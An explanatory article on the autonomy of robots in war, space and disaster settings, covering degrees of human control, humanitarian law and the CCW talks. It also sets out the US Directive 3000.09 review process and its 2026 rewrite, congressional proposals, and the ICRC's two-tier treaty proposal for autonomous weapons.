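# AI-driven robots in war zones, space and disaster sites: autonomy, human oversight and proposed limits

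## What these robots are and how human control of them is described

Robots for dangerous places move, sense and handle objects where a person would probably die or could not arrive in time. They work on battlefields, on other planets, in damaged nuclear plants and in collapsed buildings. Some carry weapons, but many do not. Newer machines include a learned component, which is software that engineers trained on data or in simulation instead of writing it as rules. Governments, armies, manufacturers and humanitarian organisations disagree about how much such a machine may do without a person. Their disagreement is easier to follow when the jobs each robot does are listed separately from the jobs a person does.

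One example is a ground robot (an uncrewed vehicle or legged machine that works on land) that carries water and ammunition to a Ukrainian trench. Soldiers usually load it and choose its route, and an operator some distance back interprets its camera feed and steers. The robot turns steering commands into wheel movements, and some models can follow stored waypoints or retrace their path if the radio link drops. It is unarmed, so nobody has to choose a target.

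No one drives NASA's rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021, in real time, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. People on Earth choose where the rover should go and which rocks it should drill, and send it a plan. The rover then builds a map of the ground from its own cameras and picks a path around the obstacles. One of its programs also picks out rocks for its laser instrument to analyse.

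The tracked robots that entered the Fukushima Daiichi reactor buildings in April 2011 relied on operators to drive them, read the radiation levels off the camera picture, and work the arm that opened the doors.

So a robot's freedom to move is separate from its freedom to use force. The Mars rover has a good deal of freedom to move but none to use force, while an automatic gun on a fixed mount could be free to fire but unable to move. Autonomy is also separate from learning. Engineers wrote most of the rover's driving software as explicit geometry and rules, whereas a legged robot steered by a person with a joystick may use a trained network to keep its balance.

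### Learned components and distribution shift

Robots can do many tasks by following written rules. In the late 1970s a robot arm at MIT took a nut off a bolt by running a short list of stored commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull outward. If the force on the arm exceeded a set value, meaning the nut was still on the thread, the arm let go and started again. A person can read such a program and work out where it will fail. Nobody has managed to write a comparable list for recognising a person under rubble or a truck under a net, so developers use machine learning for these tasks.

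A perception network passes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each of the network's categories, often with a box around the object. In training, a program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors are small.

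Engineers train movement policies mostly in simulation. A policy is a neural network that takes in joint angles, body tilt and a desired speed and outputs joint commands many times a second. The training program runs thousands of simulated robots at once and gives each a reward at every step, positive for keeping to the desired speed and negative for falling or wasting energy. It then adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Engineers vary the friction, load and motor delays between runs, hoping that the range will cover the real robot's conditions.

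More recent systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a written instruction and output motions. Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, encoded each motion as a short string of whole numbers for the movement of the hand and the state of the gripper, so the model could produce movements the same way it produced words. Many of the recordings come from people steering robots by hand. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, lists remote driving as an important source of such data. It also describes a more modest use, in which a language model translates an operator's general command into detailed robot actions and the operator stays in charge.

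It is less clear how much field robots rely on machine learning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 case studies from a 2024 workshop, including a mine-inspection drone and a set of French Army field robots. Machine learning was "not central" in eight. An underwater vehicle that follows pipes used neural networks to interpret its sonar, a fire-fighting drone used learned vision to find flames, and the nuclear sector's requirements restricted the use of learning in inspection. The sample probably leans towards systems with written rules, because many of the workshop's participants specialise in mathematical proofs about software, which are easier for written rules than for neural networks. The cases are also at least two years old.

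Some engineers deliberately limit what machine learning does in a robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and takes readings beside steel drums. Neural networks do narrow jobs such as classifying what the camera sees, while a program that follows written plans chooses the next waypoint. If the rover turns away from waypoint B because of an obstacle, an operator can ask why and get an answer from the program's record. However, the rover can still detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the planner will then choose the wrong route even if its reasoning is correct.

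That kind of mistake becomes more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a learned component was trained on and those in which it is used. Formally, the joint probability P(x, y) of inputs x and correct answers y differs between training and use. The inputs may change, as when smoke fills a corridor that was clear in every training picture, or the correct answer for the same input may change, as when a pickup truck that carried vegetables last month carries a mortar crew today. The network often gives no warning in either case, because a standard classifier divides a total score of 1 among the categories it was trained on, so an object outside those categories still gets a label, sometimes with a high score.

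Robots at dangerous sites almost inevitably meet conditions that differ from their training data. No one can photograph a reactor's wreckage before the accident, and few people can go in afterwards to collect examples. Radiation puts specks on camera images, and an explosion leaves rooms that match no floor plan. In war, an opponent also changes the conditions deliberately, with decoys, camouflage and jamming. Simulation only partly makes up for the missing data. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limits that affected some of them.

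Military planners know about the problem. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to verify, before they approve a new autonomous weapon for service, that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. Robots that follow written rules also fail when the rules' assumptions don't hold, but an engineer can find those assumptions by reading the rules, and has to test a network to find its assumptions.

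### Degrees of human control

In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person continuously steers the robot over a radio link or cable. Under human approval, which military writers call having a human "in the loop", the robot proposes an action and waits until a person permits it. Under human supervision ("on the loop"), the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Operation without intervention leaves even less human control, because nobody is watching or nobody could act in time.

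Supervised operation and operation without intervention are closer than they sound, because supervision requires a working link and enough time to intervene. If a supervised robot loses its radio link, it operates without intervention from that moment unless its software makes it stop.

For weapons, the terms matter legally and politically. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition and counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes drones with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has already marked.

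The same drone hardware, perhaps with much of the same software, can fall into either category depending on its task. A drone that homes in on a tank its operator marked is semi-autonomous, but it becomes an autonomous weapon if it is sent to find any tank of that model. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a supply robot that drove itself to the trench.

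### Two scales for the same ground

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles, and most other scales of autonomy still start from its ten-level scale. In the version that later writers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for a report. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

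European space engineers use a shorter scale. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard that the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry maintain together, defines four levels of autonomy for a spacecraft's routine mission operations. At E1, controllers on the ground operate the spacecraft in real time. At E2, it runs a plan that people wrote and stored on board. At E3, it adapts by starting stored procedures when certain events occur. At E4, it receives goals and re-plans how to reach them on its own.

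| Degree of control | Ten-level scale | European space levels |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 1 to 4: the person decides, with more or less advice | E1 |
| Human approval | 5: the computer acts once the person agrees | E2, if one counts approval of a whole plan in advance |
| Human supervision | 6 and 7: the computer acts unless the person objects, or acts and reports | E3 or E4, while the ground can watch and step in |
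| Operation without intervention | 8 to 10: the computer acts, and the person may never hear of it | E3 or E4, out of contact |

The rows match only loosely because the scales measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale grades who decides and who gets told, while the European levels grade how much of the plan the machine makes for itself. A spacecraft running an E2 plan while the Sun blocks its radio has no obvious place on the ten-level scale, because nobody can stop it, but people made every decision in the plan beforehand.

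A single number also can't show how autonomy differs between functions. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. In the same year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Beer and colleagues' ten levels of robot autonomy, summarised in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), similarly divide sensing, planning and acting between the person and the robot. Graded this way, Perseverance has high autonomy in steering around rocks and low autonomy in setting the mission's goals. A missile-defence gun might track targets without help but still need permission to fire.

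The level of human control can also change during a mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a control system for mixed teams of robots in which an operator switches between steering a single robot, giving it a task such as driving to a chosen spot, and leaving it to work through points of interest by itself. The robots act by themselves where they can, but for some measurements they pause their mission and wait for the operator to say where to place the instrument. Farrell and colleagues include the case of a French Army field challenge for human and robot teams. Its scenario does not specify which tasks the robots must do alone, and it is still an open question what anyone can guarantee about a robot that backtracks by itself after losing contact.

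ECSS treats stopping and resuming differently, a distinction none of the scales show. A spacecraft that detects a serious hazard must put itself into a safe state without waiting for human approval. Ground controllers direct its recovery from safe mode, and they must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. For deep-space missions, the standard suggests that a spacecraft should typically be able to continue normal work, within limits people set beforehand, for ten days without contact plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks radio signals.

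### Humanitarian law and the CCW

International humanitarian law applies to armed robots as it does to any other weapon used in armed conflict. The most relevant duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. The requirement to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that cannot be recalled. States that have joined Additional Protocol I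 of 1977 must also review the legality of new weapons, and US policy requires such a review for US weapons.

The forum for new rules has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the convention contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five separate protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party to the convention may propose another protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned the weapon before anyone had used it.

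An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and its chair revises a set of draft elements known as the rolling text. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a mandate. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented formal treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties gave the group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

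### Four views on limits

Some people would send robots wherever doing so could spare a human life, and think existing law is enough to govern them. Others want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. A third group, made up of manufacturers and police forces, refuses armed uses without waiting for legislation. A fourth group would keep all robots, or certain kinds, out of particular sites, such as regions of Mars where microbes from Earth might survive.

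These views differ in principle, but much of the disagreement is about facts. Two of the questions are what a robot does when its radio link fails and how far people have been right to trust robots that nobody could reach. Another is whether supervisors can notice a machine's error and stop it in time. If they mostly can't, human supervision protects people much less than they might expect. The case for relying on existing law also depends on whether robots save lives and whether some person is still responsible for the harm. Any limit, whether set by treaty, company policy or geographic boundary, needs to be one that people can define, check and agree on.

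## The case for sending robots under existing law

Supporters of sending robots under existing law think a commander should not send engineers to clear a mined road if a machine can do the job. They apply the same reasoning to a fire chief dealing with a warehouse whose roof is about to fall. They also see no need for a new treaty to govern these machines. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and an army can check each new weapon against that law before putting it into service. The United States has published its rules for such checks, and its policy illustrates what relying on existing law involves in practice.

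### The duty not to risk a person

The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser gave the moral half of the argument its best-known form in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article about remotely piloted aircraft. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Safer means count only if they are not unjust and do not make the world worse. The principle is easy to apply to bomb disposal, where it is wrong to order a technician in a padded suit forward if a robot can defuse the bomb as well.

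Under this principle, a commander who sends a person instead of a robot has to give a reason, such as a task the robot can't do. But the principle applies only when other things are equal. If a drone's operator mistakes civilians for fighters more often than a pilot on the spot would, the drone has moved the risk from the pilot to the civilians, and the principle no longer supports using it. Strawser was writing about drones that a person flies, and did not think that accepting them committed anyone to accepting weapons that choose their own targets.

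That last point limits how well the principle can justify autonomous weapons. A remotely driven robot already keeps the soldier out of the trench, so letting it choose its targets adds less to the soldier's safety than using the robot did. Autonomy still improves safety when the enemy jams the radio link or when operators have to work within artillery range.

Rescue services reason in much the same way. Under a common rule in American fire departments, crews may take large risks for a life they can save but none for a life or a building that is already lost. The decision is hard when the chief doesn't know if anyone inside is alive, and a robot that can go in and look makes it easier. Almost nobody objects to this use of robots in principle.

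Foundation, an American company that makes humanoid robots, extends the argument to infantry. Its chief executive has spoken of a "moral imperative" to send humanoids to war in place of soldiers, and the company has taken its Phantom robot to Ukraine for a trial. Foundation profits if armies agree, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false. Strawser's condition applies here too, and a humanoid that does the soldier's job badly doesn't meet it. If a cheap tracked vehicle would spare the same soldier, an army could meet the imperative without a humanoid.

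### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, addressed the harder case of machines that decide when to fire. His argument, set out most fully in the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth said they had mistreated some. Arkin doubted that better training alone would fix this.

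Arkin gave several reasons why a robot could do better than a human soldier. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the figure turns out to be armed, the army loses only a machine. A robot also would not act out of revenge for a dead friend. People under stress tend to fit new information into what they already expect, which a program need not do. Arkin suggested that this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. A robot could also combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can, and record any abuses by the soldiers working beside it.

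Arkin also proposed a design in which a component called an ethical governor stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor stores prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations taken from the mission's orders. It permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for an option whose expected civilian harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

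The governor's weak point is its input. If the perception network labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the governor will apply the correct rule to false information, as the radioactive-waste rover's planner would if it were given an obstacle that isn't there. Proportionality is even harder, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on what the rest of the army is doing that day, and someone has to enter that information into the machine. Soldiers also feel pity as well as anger and fear, and pity sometimes stops them from firing when the rules would allow it.

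Arkin's standard is that such robots should break the law less often than soldiers do in the same situation, not that they should be perfect. Arkin has supported a moratorium on deploying them until they meet it. Supporters of the argument sometimes overlook that this brings Arkin closer to the critics. The comparison is mostly hypothetical so far, since armies seldom publish error rates for their soldiers or machines.

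The US government makes a more modest version of the claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a US paper of March 2018 saying that automated targeting functions can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The 2018 paper also pointed to munitions that disable themselves if they miss, and to robots that give troops under fire more time before they have to shoot back. Weapons with these features would plausibly spare civilians. A homing missile is usually more accurate than an unguided shell. But accuracy means hitting the object aimed at, and the dispute is over whether a machine will choose the right object.

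### Rivals who will build them anyway

Some supporters would want autonomous weapons even if they doubted Arkin, because they expect other countries to field them. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US officials have said publicly that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do, but they haven't confirmed whether it is already doing so. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, asserts without giving examples that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

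Radio jamming shows why armies might want autonomous weapons. If two armies use remotely driven drones and one learns to jam the other's links, the jammed army can keep using its drones only if they can finish an attack alone or it finds another way to stay connected. Both governments could therefore end up with autonomous weapons even if neither likes them. Missile defence creates similar pressure because a crew may have only seconds to respond to many missiles at once.

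This argument is strong where jamming or speed rules out a human decision, and much weaker elsewhere. If a rival uses careless weapons, a country has reason to be able to defeat them, but that may or may not require building the same thing. The argument also doesn't count against a treaty that rivals would join and obey, since that would remove the reason for building the weapons. Its supporters generally doubt that states could agree on such a treaty or verify compliance, and US and Russian opposition to formal negotiations makes one less likely.

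### How Directive 3000.09 works

Without a new treaty, a lot depends on what armies do internally. In the United States the main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. It sets out which weapons need special permission, and from whom. It is not a ban, though some news reports have described it as one. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

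Any weapon that meets the definition of an autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval from senior officials unless it is exempt. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the program. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

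The first review covers the design and the plans. Officials have to verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and that it will break off or request more input from an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there is a plan for realistic testing against an enemy who fights back, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

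By the second review, the program must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off, and the legal review must be complete. If the program later changes the algorithms, targets, operating environment or mission so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval, it must go through both reviews again.

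The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews, as the examples below show.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator marked | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode |
| The same drone with an added mode that hunts for any tank of that model | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised gun that shoots down a wave of missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Local defence against equipment |
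| The same gun, set to fire by itself at people approaching the ship | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as targets |
| Supervised interceptor that protects a deployed uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | Defence of an uncrewed vehicle against equipment |
| Jammer that chooses by itself which enemy radars to disrupt | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Robot that carries ammunition and has no weapon | No | Outside the directive altogether |

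Most of the exemptions are understandable. Ships have used automatic guns against missiles for decades, the targets are machines, and a person is supposed to be watching. The exemption for defensive weapons rests on the assumption that an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, ordinary procurement approval and a legal review. A field commander can't turn a gun approved for missile defence on people without senior approval.

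The directive also doesn't cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, Horowitz told Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore build an autonomous weapon and test it on a range before any senior official has reviewed it. But the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes, so sending a few experimental weapons into combat would require approval even if the army never bought more.

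In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver's wording covers the reviews and their criteria but not the separate sections that require testing and a legal review of every weapon, so those duties seem to still apply. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

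It is hard for outsiders to tell how strict these reviews are. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had been reviewed, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The department has a real reason for secrecy, since a list of what a weapon failed at would be useful to an enemy. Congress should know more than the public, because the department must send it a report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But the public can't find out whether the reviews have ever stopped a bad weapon.

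### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. It sets out how to get permission for weapons that work without that approval. Many people believe US policy does require it, and the Pentagon has encouraged the belief. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes a department official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe how the department currently uses its weapons, but if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, the directive does not require it.

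The directive does require human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not necessarily manual control. For example, a commander using a weapon that searches a stretch of sea for enemy warships might exercise judgment by studying what ships are in the area, choosing the search zone, setting a time limit and deciding to launch. Nobody would then have to look at each ship before the weapon hit it.

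A US paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" "a flexible term" and argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. This is reasonable up to a point. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make a ship's missile defence useless against a large attack, but a rule loose enough for missile defence would be reckless in a crowded town. But a flexible standard is hard to break. If a weapon kills the wrong people, the department can nearly always maintain that the level of judgment was appropriate given what its officers knew at the time, and outsiders have no fixed standard against which to check that claim.

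The directive also allows for some failure, which its language about rigorous testing may obscure. Programs are meant to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Any army has to accept some errors, since any weapon that is fired can hit the wrong target. The directive doesn't give a number, so the officials who conduct the reviews decide how many to accept.

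### The order to rewrite it

NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Previously, it fell under a general rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Supporters of a yearly review have a fair point. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months.

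The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how their units use it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which describes human supervision but not human approval. A revised directive could follow the memorandum closely and be either much looser than the 2023 text or about as strict.

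The White House also wants to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. NSPM-11 calls for contracts under which no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Relying again on existing law, the department wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This demand led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons because it judged the models too unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the department is not publicly known to use any such frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described a middle course in which the military would allow different levels of autonomy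 according to the risk.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and a Marine combat veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter of June 12 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly-fire deaths among American troops and to the deaths of allies and local civilians. He also warned that the United States fights from bases in other countries, and a host government might close a base after an American weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the department had studied that possibility, how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons has anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm.

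These objections are awkward for the administration because they start from its own premise, the safety of troops and the ability to fight abroad. Gallego argues that both depend on slow, careful testing. About a week after the letter, he told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied, and added that he worried taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he expected the military to keep insisting on reliable weapons, since it has to use them. The military does have that incentive, but it is weaker when a weapon might hit the wrong people far from any American soldier than when it might fail to fire.

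The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The revision may be late, or it may be finished but unreleased. A fiscal year 2024 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some lawmakers could see a new version before the public does.

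### What Congress might write into law

The rewrite shows a weakness in relying on "existing law" in the American case. The law of war binds the United States whatever the Pentagon decides, but the senior reviews and the standard of human judgment come from a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing much of that policy into statute through its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the proposed framework.

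The framework would write the existing review process into law and define in more detail what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control. It would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and record how it selected its targets. The department would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets.

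The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted text that follows a Democratic bill fairly closely. The framework is best understood as the existing-law view with firmer guarantees. Records and an incident repository would be particularly useful, because investigators could determine after a bad strike what the machine had detected and why it fired, and reviewers could use those findings in the next review. Supervision is harder to guarantee, because operators cannot use a manual-control fail-safe on a drone that has lost its communications link.

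The framework's legal duty to test weapons rigorously also depends on having people to carry out the tests. The framework would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for judging whether weapons work under realistic conditions, but Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead extend the directive to AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The present directive focuses on the weapon itself. If planning software puts a school on a target list and an officer approves it, a missile that hits the school as ordered complies with the directive, even though it kills children.

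Both are committee drafts. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include robust guardrails in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The Senate framework therefore shows what one committee would support, but it is not yet law.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rules are under revision, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use many more of these machines. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the scattered drone work of the American armed forces under one four-star headquarters. He attributed Ukraine's success less to any one type of drone than to a system built to adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would both buy and use equipment, so that soldiers, engineers and companies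 could change a design in response to what happened at the front. Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, and a memo of November 30 set a target of October 1, 2027, for its first operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Despite the command's name, much of what it buys may be drones that people steer, since its approved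 mission covers cheap "unmanned capabilities" in general.

For autonomous weapons, the plan will strain the review process. The directive requires both senior reviews again when a change to the algorithms or targets takes a weapon outside its earlier approval. The new command hopes units will update their drones' software every few weeks, which could produce such changes faster than three senior officials can examine them. The directive partly addresses this by calling for software that engineers can reprogram quickly and for automated tests after each change. But if the changes came fast enough, the department would have to approve broad families of weapons in advance, use the waiver often, or loosen the definition of a substantial change. Any of these might be defensible, but each would leave the reviewers knowing less about the weapon that soldiers actually use.

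### The facts this view depends on

The case for sending unarmed robots needs little more than evidence that they can do the job. A supply robot can take a load to a trench so that nobody has to carry it under fire, and if it gets stuck, its owner loses a robot and a delivery.

The case for armed robots depends on additional conditions. Strawser's principle applies only when robots replace soldiers on missions an army would have carried out anyway. It doesn't support extra attacks that commanders order only because no soldier is at risk. Arkin's argument holds only if robots can identify people and judge harm at least as well as frightened soldiers do, even in smoke, under jamming and against decoys. The exemptions for defensive weapons assume that a supervisor can notice an error and stop the weapon within seconds. Reviewers must be able to reject a weapon that commanders badly want, and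 when an approved weapon kills the wrong people, investigators must be able to trace the decision to a person who can be held responsible.

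## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Many governments doubt that armies will meet these conditions while each one interprets the law and reviews weapons for itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps people affected by war, has asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty, and its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. Both organisations accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but they object that it leaves most of the limits to each army's judgment. They want to ban two kinds of weapon outright.

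### Two tiers of rules

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is the fullest statement of the proposal. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The weapon doesn't have to contain any AI, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

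The first tier bans any weapon whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a drone whose learned component keeps changing after launch. It also bans any autonomous weapon that targets people directly.

The second tier restricts all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. Commanders would have to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many times it strikes. They could use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. If the design made that impossible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself. Armies would probably find the rule about civilians hardest to accept, since it rules out using these weapons in almost any inhabited town.

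Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons already operate within limits like these. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and nearly always under supervision. But armies are now investing in swarms, wider lists of targets and loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that target people to be banned before armies come to depend on them. States adopted their first modern rules on landmines in 1980 and took another 17 years to ban anti-personnel mines. They have also written detailed technical limits before. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon only if, among other conditions, it releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one detects a single target object and can destroy itself.

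### The legal argument

The law of war requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to meet the duties of distinction and proportionality. With most weapons, they judge a particular target at a known time and place, but a commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area, until it stops working. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon. A commander who releases a drone over a district for six hours would have to foresee every vehicle that might match its target profile in that time. The restrictions in the second tier make this manageable, because each limit on time, area or target leaves the commander fewer strikes to foresee.

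The type of target matters because some targets stay lawful for longer than others. A tank is a military objective all day, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon. Some targets are also easier to identify. An enemy submarine has a signature quite unlike a merchant ship's, while the utility trucks that soldiers borrow look just like the ones civilians use to flee.

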